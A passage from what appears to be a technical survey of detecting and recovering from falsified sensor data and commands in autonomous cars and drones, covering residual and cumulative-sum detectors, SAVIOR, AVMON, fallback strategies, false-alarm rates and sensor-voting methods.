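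Xu and colleagues use different rules for false odometry and false position. A mismatch score above 40 indicates false odometry. If the score stays below 20 but the reported position changes by more than a set amount between steps, the detector reports a false position, because the images fit the robot's motion while the position does not. (The printed formula for the second rule has its last inequality reversed, but the text and plots make the intended meaning clear.)

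The researchers tested message injection by connecting Apollo 7.0 to the CARLA simulator and changing messages inside Apollo. When they gradually shifted the reported position sideways, the simulated car veered into a roadside obstacle and the score rose to 132. The score stayed normal when they changed the position abruptly, but the second rule triggered the alarm.

Outside fog, the detector found 99.5 per cent of attacks, a figure that also covers attacks that hid or mislabelled objects. The researchers ran ten simulations of each attack in each scenario. The average delay was 75 milliseconds for false odometry and 82 milliseconds for false position. A car at 108 km/h travels about 2.5 metres in 82 milliseconds. These delays are far shorter than those of Sabir and colleagues, mainly because the false values changed quickly. The rule for false position is triggered by a large change between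 steps, so a slow drift could stay below its threshold indefinitely.

In fog, the detector found none of the attacks because the camera could not supply enough reliable points. It also raised false alarms on highways, because fewer points stay in view long enough at high speed. The paper does not give a false-alarm rate. Tests on a small physical robot covered only hidden and mislabelled objects, so the results for odometry and position come only from simulation.

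The detector's rule for false odometry also assumes that the camera is right. If someone has falsified the images, genuine odometry will not match them, and a car that rejected its odometry would lose the correct source. A cautious fallback would slow the car until a third source, such as lidar, can show which of the two is wrong. A coordinated attack on both the camera and odometry would keep the mismatch low and raise no alarm.

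## Comparing the car's motion with its commands

Lane markings, satellite positions and odometry all reach the software as measurements, which an attacker may be able to falsify. The software can also check the car's motion against the commands it has just sent to the steering, throttle and brakes, which don't come from a sensor. If it commands the brakes to slow the car at 3 m/s², the car's speed should fall by 0.3 m/s in the next tenth of a second. If the speed sensor shows no change, either the sensor or the brakes may be at fault.

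This check needs a model that predicts the next reading from the last state and command, and a rule for deciding when the actual reading differs too much from the prediction. Most of the experiments used drones and model cars, so their results don't apply directly to a full-size car.

### Predicting the next reading

The simplest model covers speed:

$$v_{k+1} = v_k + a_k\,\Delta t,$$

where $v_k$ is the speed at step $k$, $a_k$ is the commanded acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. For heading, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, use the bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel on the car's centreline:

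$$\psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + \Delta t\,\frac{v_k}{l_r}\sin\beta_k, \qquad \beta_k = \arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f + l_r}\tan\delta_k\right).$$

Here $\psi_k$ is the heading, $\delta_k$ is the commanded angle of the front wheels, and $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from the car's centre of mass to its front and rear axles. The angle $\beta_k$ is the difference between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of mass moves.

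Suppose both distances are 1.35 metres, the car is travelling at 54 km/h and the commanded wheel angle is 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees). The model predicts that the car will turn at about 9.5 degrees a second. If the gyroscope, which measures rotation, reads 4 degrees a second, the residual is 5.5 degrees a second. The gyroscope reading may be false, the steering may not have followed the command, or the model may be wrong for this road.

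This comparison tests the sensors that measure the car's own motion and the actuators that produce it. It can't detect false data that causes the planner to issue the wrong commands. If a ghost obstacle in the lidar data causes braking, the car slows down as commanded, so the residual stays close to zero.

### Adding up small residuals

An alarm for every large residual would react to every bump in the road. The cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, combines successive residuals instead, as do LD3 and the learned controller that Chen and colleagues tested with openpilot:

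$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\ S(t-1) + |r(t)| - b\bigr).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the residual at step $t$ and $b$ is a fixed allowance for ordinary error. The test raises an alarm when the sum $S$ exceeds a threshold.

Take $b = 0.2$ and a threshold of 1.0, with $S$ starting at zero. A constant residual of 0.5 adds 0.3 at each step, so the sum goes from 0.3 to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, and the alarm comes at the fourth step. A constant residual of 0.2 adds nothing and never raises an alarm. Changing the two settings has different effects:

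| Allowance $b$ | Threshold | Alarm for a constant residual of 0.5 | Largest constant residual that never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 4th step | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 7th step | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 11th step | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 3rd step | 0.1 |

Raising the threshold or the allowance delays the alarm, but only raising the allowance lets a larger constant residual go undetected indefinitely. The allowance has to exceed the average residual in normal driving, so the settings in the last row may be unusable even though they detect errors best. If genuine residuals average 0.15 and $b$ is 0.1, the sum grows by 0.05 per step on average and causes a false alarm about every 20 steps, or every two seconds at ten steps a second.

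A small undetected error can matter if it lasts. A speed reading that is wrong by 0.2 m/s makes the estimated distance travelled wrong by 12 metres after a minute. If a Kalman filter makes the prediction, the residual may also understate the error, because the filter can follow false readings as it can follow a false position.

Using different thresholds for different kinds of driving can improve the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used such thresholds in a cumulative-sum test and got shorter delays than with one global threshold, at the same or lower false-alarm rates. The test monitored how well software predicted the movement of traffic rather than attacks, but the approach may also help detect attacks because the residuals of a vehicle model also vary with the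 manoeuvre.

### Control invariants

An invariant is a relation that should always hold. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, derived "control invariants" that describe how a vehicle and its controller respond together to a target, such as a new roll angle for a drone. They used a linear model:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + Du_k.$$

The vector $x_k$ describes the vehicle's internal state, $u_k$ is the target and $y_k$ is the predicted reading. Software finds the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ by fitting the model to recorded journeys. For one drone, about five flights were enough for a stable fit. The researchers could add the finished check to compiled control software without its source code.

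Their alarm rule predates the use of the cumulative sum in this line of work. It averages the squared residuals over a window of half a second to five seconds, depending on the vehicle, and compares the average with a threshold at every step. When the window ends, the program clears the total and restarts the model from the measured state. This keeps small model errors from building up but also discards evidence of a weak attack.

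Choi and colleagues tested the check on 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, using four real vehicles (three drones and a small rover) and six simulated ones. It detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average, and slowed the control software by less than 2.3 per cent. In more detailed trials on a real drone and rover, it detected false inertial readings on the drone after 0.1 seconds and a false satellite position on the rover after 0.6 seconds. It took 1.1 seconds to detect a corrupted control setting because the effect on the drone's motion built up gradually.

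The 20 normal journeys per vehicle produced no false alarms, but for any one vehicle that result would still be compatible with a false alarm in about one journey in seven. The attacks were also fairly easy to detect, since they produced residuals far above the threshold. Choi and colleagues assumed that the attacker lacked information about at least one of the vehicle's physical properties, its control settings or its planned manoeuvres.

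### SAVIOR

SAVIOR made two changes to the detector and one to how it was tested. It replaced the linear model with textbook nonlinear equations of motion, such as the bicycle model, and fitted only unknown constants like a drone's mass. An extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear models, makes the predictions. SAVIOR also replaced the window with a cumulative sum for each sensor, so evidence of a weak attack is no longer discarded when a window ends.

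Quinonez and colleagues changed the testing by assuming an attacker who knows the detector and stays just below its threshold. Such an attack never triggers an alarm, so they measured how far it could push the vehicle off course. In a 20-second test with false altitude readings, a drone protected by the older method crashed without an alarm. With SAVIOR, the drone's altitude changed slowly, and it returned to the correct height when the attack ended.

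SAVIOR detected nearly all ordinary attacks on a drone with a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent. The older method matched this only with a false-alarm rate of around 40 per cent. On a small car built on a radio-controlled chassis, SAVIOR detected a false camera image of the lane after 0.1 seconds. It could check the camera because it also predicted the car's distance from the line the car was following. The detector used about 5.4 per cent of the drone's processor time and 2.3 per cent of the car's.

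### AVMON

Even a nonlinear model makes errors in sharp turns, because an extended Kalman filter approximates each short step with a straight line. It also leaves out anything that the equations don't describe. In 2024, Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, in *AVMON*, addressed both problems by training a neural network to predict the filter's error. If $y$ is the reading, $\hat{y}$ the filter's prediction and $\hat{e}$ the error that the network expects, the residual becomes

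$$r = y - \hat{y} - \hat{e}.$$

They also used an optimisation program to tune the filter's noise settings, and a test that gives recent residuals more weight than old ones. The table shows how the tuning and the network improved position predictions, in metres:

| Version | Average error, closed track | Largest error, closed track | Average error, straight track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1.77 | 8.92 | 0.08 |
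| Tuned filter | 1.06 | 6.46 | 0.04 |
| Tuned filter and neural network | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

Nearly all the benefit came in turns. The plain filter was already accurate to within 16 centimetres on the straight track, so a threshold loose enough to allow for its errors in turns would be far too loose on the straight.

The researchers used a small radio-controlled car, the CARLA simulator and a real drone flight controller connected to a simulated drone. In the drone tests, AVMON detected close to 100 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, while SAVIOR needed a false-alarm rate of over 30 per cent to match it. AVMON was also 0.6 seconds faster on average. When the attacker stayed below the threshold, AVMON allowed smaller deviations than SAVIOR did. Abdo and colleagues point out that this only slows the attacker, but the extra time might allow a slower check, such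 as comparison with a position from roadside equipment, to find the error. A rate limit on commands has a similar effect.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also combines a mathematical model of the vehicle's momentary state with machine learning for the variations of normal driving. The learned part depends on the quality of its training data, and Abdo and colleagues expect AVMON to become less accurate in conditions that the data doesn't cover.

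| Detector | Physical equipment in the tests | Added computing load |
|---|---|---|
| Control invariants (Choi and colleagues) | Three drones and a small rover | Below 2.3% |
| SAVIOR (Quinonez and colleagues) | A drone and a small car | 5.4% on the drone, 2.3% on the car |
| AVMON (Abdo and colleagues) | A drone's flight controller and a small car | 10% for the drone, 4.1% for the car |

The three teams measured computing load in different ways, so the last column is only a rough comparison. The false-alarm rates need more caution because they rose when another team ran the tests. Control invariants had no false alarms in their designers' tests but about 40 per cent in SAVIOR's, and SAVIOR's rate was under 2 per cent in its own tests but over 30 per cent in AVMON's. Each time, the designers of the newer system chose the tests, which included weaker attacks or sharper manoeuvres. The models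 have improved, but the newest detector's false-alarm rate may also be higher when another team tests it.

All three teams also inserted the false values in software. This gave them precise control of the error, which an attacker acting on a sensor from outside usually lacks.

### Grip, load and wind

No one has published a test of any of these detectors on a full-size car. A model car is a poor substitute in one respect, because its tyres rarely come close to their limit of grip at low speed, so the simple bicycle model, which assumes that the wheels roll where they point, fits it well.

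A faster car needs a model that includes its mass and tyres. Mousavi, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Resilient Data-Driven Event-Triggered Secure Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the standard form, in which the sideways force on the front tyres is

$$F = C\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the slip angle between the direction the wheels point and the direction they travel, and $C$ is the tyres' cornering stiffness. The formula holds up to a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s². Beyond that, the force grows more slowly than the angle, and the model predicts more turning than the tyres can produce. An emergency swerve at 6 m/s² exceeds this limit, so the residual may become large when it is most important that the car keeps steering.

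On a slippery road the model fails much earlier. The car in the first example would need a sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s² to turn at 9.5 degrees a second. If ice limits that acceleration to 1 m/s², the car can turn at only 3.8 degrees a second. Its gyroscope would then correctly report about 4 degrees a second, the same reading that looked suspicious on a dry road. The detector could use a looser threshold on ice, but it would first need evidence of the ice from a source that an attacker hasn't falsified.

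A car's load changes how it responds to the throttle and brakes. A braking force that slows a 1,500-kilogram car at 3 m/s² slows it at only 2.4 m/s² with 400 kilograms of passengers and luggage on board. If the model doesn't account for the load, its predicted speed is wrong by 0.6 m/s after one second. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each expected configuration. A car could also estimate its mass while driving, but it would be using the same sensors that the check is meant to test.

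Wind affects drones more than cars, because tyres resist a sideways push. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues, the residual stayed small in winds of up to 25 m/s and rose sharply at 30 m/s. SAVIOR raised false alarms in simulated gusts, probably because a more sensitive detector also reacts to smaller disturbances. Adding a wind sensor to the simulated drone removed those alarms. If the tyres did not resist, a side force of 750 newtons would accelerate a 1,500-kilogram car at 0.5 m/s² and move it 25 centimetres in a second. The car normally steers against the wind to stay straight, but a model that leaves out wind would predict a turn from that steering command.

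### Recovering after an alarm

After an alarm has discredited a sensor, the car still has to steer. The controller can use the model as a virtual sensor, replacing measured readings with predicted ones. Abdo and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. Prediction errors accumulate, as in dead reckoning. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 72 km/h needs 50 metres to stop. If its predicted heading is wrong by one degree from the start, it ends up 0.87 metres to one side, which is enough to put a typical car's wheels on the lane line.

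*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two controllers. The normal controller flies the drone until an alarm goes off, then a recovery controller flies it to a safe region. In the paper's example, false satellite data makes a drone appear higher than it is, so it descends. The recovery controller uses a physical model to predict the true altitude and brings the drone back up.

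This controller relies on the model alone unless the detector has identified the false sensor, in which case it keeps using the others. Both versions returned the drone to the safe region more often than earlier methods did, and the version that used the remaining sensors came closer to the middle of the region. Identifying the sensor helped only slightly in this case, probably because the recovery was short.

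The safe region has to be defined before the flight, which is a problem if conditions change. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues therefore propose having a vision-language model choose it, for example by picking an empty rooftop over a crowded one. A separate program would check that the drone could reach the chosen place safely. They had not yet evaluated this planner.

Recovery can itself cause an accident, so *SpecGuard* (2024), a recovery system for robotic vehicles, takes the mission's specifications into account while bringing the vehicle back under control. It succeeded in 92.1 per cent of cases, about twice the rate of two earlier systems, and had no collisions when recovery failed. The absence of collisions is arguably the more important result for road vehicles, because a car that can't complete its journey can still avoid hitting anything.

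A vehicle can change its own motion to gather evidence about which sensor is false. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a method that estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack, updates it with each alarm and disables sensors for which it becomes too high. When the evidence is unclear, the method makes a small control movement for which the competing explanations predict different motions. For instance, a frozen speed sensor is hard to detect while a car travels at constant speed on a straight road, but briefly reducing the throttle would expose it. Choi and colleagues suggested a similar self-test in 2018. In dense traffic, such movements would have to be small enough not to disturb the vehicles behind.

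Recovery work on cars is less advanced than on drones. *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (Huisman, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) simulates a platoon, a line of cars that follow each other closely and exchange data by radio. Each car runs four versions of its speed controller. Two use the measured acceleration of the car ahead and two use its requested acceleration, and each version has its own copy of the data. With genuine data, all four compute the same command. If one version's command differs, the car uses another version and resets the affected one when the attack ends.

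This avoids any break in control, but the car must have three independent measurements of both its own speed and the gap ahead, and the scheme works only if the attacker falsifies no more than one sensor at a time. Its basic conditions also require the commands to be exactly equal, so it would need tolerances for real, noisy sensors. The four versions agree only if the car ahead turns requested acceleration into actual acceleration as quickly as assumed in the model, which a heavily loaded car might not do.

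Mousavi and colleagues address false steering commands rather than false sensor data. Their software treats the false part of the command as an unknown quantity in the vehicle model, estimates it from the difference between the car's actual and predicted paths, and subtracts it from the next command. If something adds 0.02 radians to the steering, the controller requests 0.02 radians less once it has estimated this error. The method works without identifying the cause, so a crosswind mistaken for an attack would lead to a useful correction rather than an unnecessary stop. However, it depends on genuine measurements of the car's path and heading.

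The researchers based their model on 50 seconds of data from an instrumented Range Rover travelling at 54 to 108 km/h. They tested the controller only in simulation.

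## Delay and false alarms across the cases

The detectors described so far took anywhere from less than a tenth of a second to more than half a minute to raise an alarm. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car travels 2 metres in 100 milliseconds and 700 metres in 35 seconds. Detection is also only part of the delay. The time from the first false input to a safe response is

$$T = t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{choose}} + t_{\text{vehicle}},$$

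where the terms are the time to compute the check, to wait for enough frames, to choose a fallback and for the vehicle to respond physically. The first two make up the detection delay. At speed $v$, the car covers a distance $vT$ in the meantime.

### Where the time goes

A range check makes only two comparisons, which take a modern processor far less than a microsecond. Checks that use neural networks typically take tens of milliseconds, and their published running times need careful reading. For the lidar check 3D-TC2, You and colleagues report 24 milliseconds per scan. They measured about 5 milliseconds of this and took the other 19, for motion prediction, from another paper. The total also assumes that a fast object detector runs in parallel. With the slower of the two detectors they tested, which takes 50 milliseconds, the total would be about 55 milliseconds.

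Some checks run once per object, so their total running time grows with the number of objects. Shadow-Catcher takes 4.4 milliseconds on average to check a real car. Checking twenty cars one after another would take 88 milliseconds, nearly all of the 100 milliseconds between scans at ten scans a second. Hau and colleagues give 46.6 milliseconds as the worst case for a false car, but this is the average plus one standard deviation, so some cases probably take longer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) profiled PhySense and found that most of the delay came from the main processor, which is why running tasks in parallel nearly halved the delay.

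The number of frames a detector uses is a poor guide to its delay. 3D-TC2 and ADoPT use many earlier scans, but the car already has those in memory when a false object appears. PercepGuard needs about five frames of the suspicious object itself, which arrive only after the attack has begun. In its test recordings, five frames spanned 0.8 seconds, in which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 16 metres.

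Even a check that needs only one frame is delayed while it waits for that frame. LD3 runs 20 times a second, but Shen and colleagues found two highway cases in which the position error grew so quickly between checks that it had almost reached the lane line before LD3 could respond.

Research papers rarely report how long it takes to choose a fallback. A planner that produces a new path ten times a second can add as much as 100 milliseconds of delay. LD3 simplifies this step by setting the response in advance.

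The vehicle's own response is often the longest of the four delays. One of Autoware's steering controllers is set by default for steering that starts to respond 0.24 seconds after a command and takes another 0.27 seconds, its time constant, to complete about 63 per cent of the change. The car travels 10 metres in those 0.51 seconds.

Suppose a check takes 24 milliseconds to compute, waits 200 milliseconds for more frames and passes its alarm to a planner that needs 100 milliseconds. With another 510 milliseconds for the steering, the total delay is 834 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travels about 17 metres. Computing accounts for only 3 per cent of the delay, so faster code would barely help. In ADoPT, by contrast, computing alone takes 2.1 seconds, enough time for the vehicle to travel 42 metres.

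A rate limit works without an alarm, so it has no detection delay, but it slows genuine commands as well as false ones. It also slows recovery from a false command. With a limit of 0.3 radians per second, half a second of false steering can turn the wheels by 0.15 radians, and the fallback then takes another half second to straighten them.

### False alarms per hour

If a check runs $f$ times a second and has a false-alarm rate $p$, the average number of false alarms per hour is

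$$N = 3600\,f\,p.$$

At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent gives 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. Passengers would not accept a car that stopped that often.

A common remedy is to respond only after three alarms in a row. At ten checks a second, this delays the response by 200 milliseconds, during which the car travels 4 metres. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be $0.001^3$, or one in a billion, and the car would average one false response in about 28,000 hours of driving.

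Errors in successive frames are often not independent. Most of Shadow-Catcher's false alarms came from real objects with something larger behind them. A car parked in front of a lorry will usually still be in front of it a tenth of a second later, so the error is likely to recur. Tracking software can also turn an intermittent detection error into a continuous one, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey, and any check that relies on the track will then receive the same error repeatedly.

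If each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the 36 alarms an hour come in about 3.6 bursts averaging ten frames each. Since 81 per cent of bursts last at least three frames, the car would still respond falsely about 2.9 times an hour. The rule still delays the response by the same 4 metres of travel but removes only a fifth of the false responses.

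The rule also delays correct alarms. If a check detects a false object in 94 per cent of scans, independently in each scan, it raises three alarms in the first three scans only 83 per cent of the time. A cumulative sum also trades delay against false alarms. Combining two checks whose errors have different causes, such as one on lidar shadows and one on camera images, may work better than repeating the same check. Either way, a designer should count bursts of false alarms in long recordings of ordinary driving instead of multiplying probabilities.

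### The detectors side by side

The table lists the published figures. A dash marks a missing figure, and "retest" marks a false-alarm rate that another team measured. "Recordings" means recorded sensor data, usually with false data added afterwards.

| Detector | What it compares | Hardware | Running time | Frames needed | False-alarm rate | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO, Sun and colleagues | Detected vehicle with the free space inside its box | Core i7-6700K, RTX 2080 | 8.5 ms per vehicle | 1 | –; retest about 47% of scans | Recordings |
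| Shadow-Catcher, Hau and colleagues | Object with its lidar shadow | Core i7-7800X | 3–6 ms per real object, 17–20 ms per false one | 1 | 6.9% of real objects | Recordings |
| 3D-TC2, You and colleagues | Object with motion in earlier scans | Core i7-7800X, GTX 1050 | 24 ms per scan | 20 earlier scans | –; retest 16–21% of scans | Recordings |
| ADoPT, Cho and colleagues | Lidar points with earlier scans | Two Xeon 4110, RTX 2080 | 2.1 s; 0.7 s with lower accuracy | 10 earlier scans | 4.5–9.3% of scans | Recordings |
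| MirrorGuard, Bouferroum and colleagues | Lidar points with mirror surfaces | Ordinary processor | 59 ms per scan | Several | – | Recordings, simulation |
| Depth comparison, Zhang | Lidar distance with stereo distance | – | – | 1 from each sensor | Set at 0, 1 or 5% | Recordings |
| AION, Shahriar and colleagues | Timing of camera and lidar frames | Server with three graphics cards | – | 5 from each sensor | – | Recordings |
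| PercepGuard, Man and colleagues | Object's label with its track | – | – | About 5 of the object | 5–8% of tracks | Recordings, simulation, staged drives |
| PhySense, Yu and colleagues | Label with size, texture, behaviour and interactions | – | 37 ms | – | 0–5% of clips | Recordings, simulation, road drives |
| LD3, Shen and colleagues | Position with lane markings | – | –; runs 20 times a second | 1 or more | 0% on the tested drives | Recordings, simulation, test vehicle |
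| Visual odometry check, Xu and colleagues | Odometry and position with camera images | – | –; total detection delay 75–82 ms | 2 or more | – | Simulation |
| Satellite check, Sabir and colleagues | Satellite movement with odometry | – | –; total detection delay 3.5–35 s | Many | 0.3–12.7% | Recordings |
| Control invariants, Choi and colleagues | Motion with commands | On-board controllers | Under 2.3% added load | Window of 0.5–5 s | None in 20 journeys per vehicle; retest about 40% | Drones, rover, simulation |
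| SAVIOR, Quinonez and colleagues | Motion with commands | On-board controllers | 2.3–5.4% added load | Varies with the residual | Under 2%; retest over 30% | Drone, model car, simulation |
| AVMON, Abdo and colleagues | Motion with commands | On-board controllers | 4.1–10% added load | Varies with the residual | Under 1% | Drone controller, model car, simulation |

Ranking the detectors by these numbers would be a mistake, because the false-alarm rates are shares of different things. ADoPT's lower rate, 4.5 per cent, is a share of scans, so at ten scans a second it would mean 27 false alarms a minute. PercepGuard's rate, 5 per cent, is a share of object tracks, so it would mean one false alarm a minute if the car met 20 new objects in that time.

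CARLO's retest with a different lidar showed that the choice of data matters just as much. SAVIOR also did poorly on new data. When Shen and colleagues ran it on recordings from a full-size car, it was only slightly better than random guessing. On a drive with many turns, the position predicted by its simple vehicle model was off by an average of 1.08 metres within a second. A deviation of half a metre is enough to take a car out of a narrow lane, whereas the drone attacks that SAVIOR had detected aimed for deviations of around 50 metres.

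Hardware also makes the running times hard to compare. The lidar detectors ran on desktop or server processors, while a car's computer would have to run perception and planning as well as the detector. A fair ranking would require testing every detector on the same computer with the same sensors, both against the same attacks and on the same long drives without attacks.

### Choosing a fallback

A car that ignores the suspicious source can keep moving normally, so this fallback disturbs traffic least. It works only if the software knows which source is false and the remaining sensors are good enough to drive with. Ignoring a single object is riskier because the alarm may be wrong, as the 3D-TC2 and PercepGuard papers both warn.

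Slowing down is useful when the software can't yet tell what is wrong. Halving the speed from 20 to 10 m/s halves the distance covered during each delay and cuts the braking distance at 4 m/s² from 50 metres to 12.5. Braking early also means the car is already slowing if the obstacle is real, and it is easy to reverse. Half a second of braking at 2 m/s² takes only 3.6 km/h off the speed, which the car can regain if the next frames show that the alarm was false.

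Stopping in the lane suits a car that can no longer trust its position estimate. Shen and colleagues also considered having the car continue in its lane until the system recovered, but that requires an accurate position, as does pulling over. LD3 brakes at 4 m/s², below the 4.6 m/s² they cite as the limit for steady control. Stopping took less than a second on local roads, where the car's speed at the alarm averaged only 14 km/h, and about 7 seconds on highways.

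A vehicle can hand over to a driver only if someone is ready to take control. Even then, at 20 m/s it travels 50 metres during the usual reaction time of 2.5 seconds. A driverless taxi has no driver, so it needs one of the other fallbacks. For the same reason, Shen and colleagues rejected earlier recovery methods for drones and small robots, which keep the vehicle under control only until a human operator takes over.

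There is little evidence on the harm of needless braking, and none of the studies in the table measured that harm in public traffic. The most direct evidence comes from MirrorGuard's simulations, in which an undefended car stopped for a phantom and a rear-end collision followed. Shen and colleagues argue that stopping in the lane should not cause a collision if the vehicle behind keeps a safe distance and speed.

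That condition is hard to meet in dense traffic. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one second apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 50 metres. The second car starts 20 metres behind, so it has 70 metres in which to stop. It covers 30 metres before its driver brakes and must then brake at 5 m/s² to stop in the remaining 40. This is hard braking but possible on a dry road. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², the second has 15 metres left and would need to brake at more than 13 m/s², which is beyond what ordinary tyres can provide. Full emergency braking should therefore require stronger evidence than gentle braking does, unless a collision ahead is imminent.

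### When an alarm is enough for the attacker

If every alarm stops the car, an attacker can stop it just by triggering an alarm, even with unconvincing data. A stricter check can therefore make the car easier to disrupt, although it also makes undetected deception harder. For example, LD3 stops the car unnecessarily when only the lane detection is false.

A fallback that removes objects carries a different risk, because an attacker might try to make a real pedestrian look false. Shadow-Catcher's second stage is meant to address this risk. Repeated alarms can also weaken the defence over time if the operator responds by loosening the thresholds or switching the check off.

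The defender can reduce the attacker's gain by matching the response to the evidence. After a single unconfirmed alarm, the car might brake slightly and widen the gap to the vehicle ahead. It would stop fully only if an independent source confirmed the danger or the car could no longer steer reliably. The operator should also record where alarms occur. If several cars raise the same alarm at the same place, the cause is probably outside the cars, such as an attacker or a glass bus shelter.

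## Attacks that falsify several inputs at once

A second source can confirm an alarm only if the attacker has not falsified that source too. Nearly every check described so far compares a suspect value with one that the designers assume is genuine, such as a camera image, a lane line or the car's own speed. In a coordinated attack, the false inputs agree, so they pass the check. The protection from extra sensors therefore depends on how much harder it is to falsify two inputs than one.

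### The argument for redundancy

The usual case for having several sensors rests on four premises:

1. The sensors observe the same fact.
2. They fail independently of each other.
3. The attacker controls only some of them.
4. The comparison between them is trustworthy.

If all four hold, genuine readings will contradict the false ones and expose the attack. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenge a strong version of this belief, which holds that as long as one source is genuine, some fusion algorithm could always use it to correct the result.

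Falsifying one sensor can be enough to mislead a program that combines data from several. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five programs that combine camera and radar data, falsifying only one sensor at a time. Moderate disturbances of the camera image severely degraded the results, even though the radar data were genuine. False radar data had smaller effects, because the programs depend heavily on the camera and filter the sparse radar points.

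The sensors must also measure the same thing. A car may have ten cameras, but those facing backwards cannot see a lorry ahead, and a single forward-facing camera gives only a rough estimate of its distance. Often only two or three sensors are useful for measuring any one thing.

The independence of two sensor systems is easy to overestimate. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If the lidar system misses a tenth of the obstacles that the camera system misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, they miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. These probabilities describe accidental failures. An attacker who can cause both misses will cause them together, so the protection added by the second system depends on whether deceiving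 it takes extra equipment, access or knowledge.

### When two sensors disagree

A sensor reading with a margin of error is an interval, and the sensor is correct if the true value lies inside it. *Functional Characterization of Fault Tolerant Integration in Distributed Sensor Networks* (1991) explains that any two correct intervals must overlap, because both contain the true value. If one speed sensor gives 48 to 52 km/h and another gives 70 to 74, at least one is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, because the readings would be the same whether the car was travelling at 50 km/h with a false second sensor or at 72 with a false first one.

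The braking rule in a car with two sensors determines which error an attacker can cause by deceiving only one of them. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker can create a phantom obstacle by deceiving one sensor but must deceive both to hide a real one. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, deceiving one sensor is enough to hide a real obstacle, but creating a phantom requires deceiving both. Braking on either detection is usually safer when an obstacle is close ahead, but the car then brakes for either sensor's false alarms.

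### Voting with three or more sensors

A third sensor makes a majority possible. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a method for combining sensors that each report an interval. If at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least $n - f$ of the intervals. The method finds the lowest and highest values that lie in that many intervals and returns the range between them. Computers use a refined version of it to choose between internet time servers.

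Suppose the true speed is 50 km/h, and the designer has allowed for one faulty sensor out of three:

| Readings (km/h) | False readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [48, 52], [49, 53], [70, 74] | The last one | [49, 52] |
| [48, 52], [70, 74], [71, 75] | The last two | [71, 74] |

The method gives the right answer and identifies the false sensor when only one reading is false, but two false readings that agree cause it to give a wrong answer and reject the genuine sensor. If the error stayed the same, a cruise control set to 50 km/h would then slow the car to about 28 km/h.

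Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to confirm that the interval contains the correct value as long as the number of faulty sensors stays within the assumed limit. The case in the second row of the table exceeds that limit. Rushby generally prefers a variant whose result changes only slightly when the readings change slightly, because Marzullo's interval can jump. For example, [48, 52], [52, 56] and [56, 60] give [52, 56], since 52 and 56 each lie in two intervals. If the last interval moves up by 0.1, only 52 still lies in two, and the upper end of the result drops from 56 to 52.

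*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses single values instead of intervals. With $N$ sensors, of which at most $q$ are false, it considers every group $J$ of $N - q$ sensors. It calculates each group's average $\hat{d}_J$ and the largest difference between that average and any reading $D_i$ in the group:

$$\pi_J = \max_{i \in J} |\hat{d}_J - D_i|.$$

The estimate comes from the group with the smallest $\pi_J$. If three measured distances are 50, 51 and 72 metres and at most one is false, the estimate is 50.5 metres, the average of 50 and 51, because that pair differs least from its average.

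This method needs more than half of the sensors to give genuine readings, so that every group contains at least one. If genuine readings are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, a group of only genuine readings has a $\pi_J$ of at most $2\varepsilon$. The chosen group's $\pi_J$ is no larger, so its average is within $2\varepsilon$ of a genuine reading and within $3\varepsilon$ of the truth. With sensors accurate to half a metre, the estimate is at most 1.5 metres off, whatever the false sensors report.

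Voting is also unreliable when a single cause can falsify most of the inputs. The platoon controller by Huisman and colleagues takes a majority vote on the gap ahead, for example from one lidar and two cameras. It can tolerate one false copy of the gap and one of the car's own speed at the same time. But if low sun gave both cameras the same wrong distance, the vote would reject the lidar's correct reading.

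### Why half the sensors is the limit

Successive readings contain more information than a single vote, because the car's present position limits where it can be a moment later. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, a preprint of a paper published in 2014, worked out how many false sensors a system can tolerate when it uses this information. Their model is

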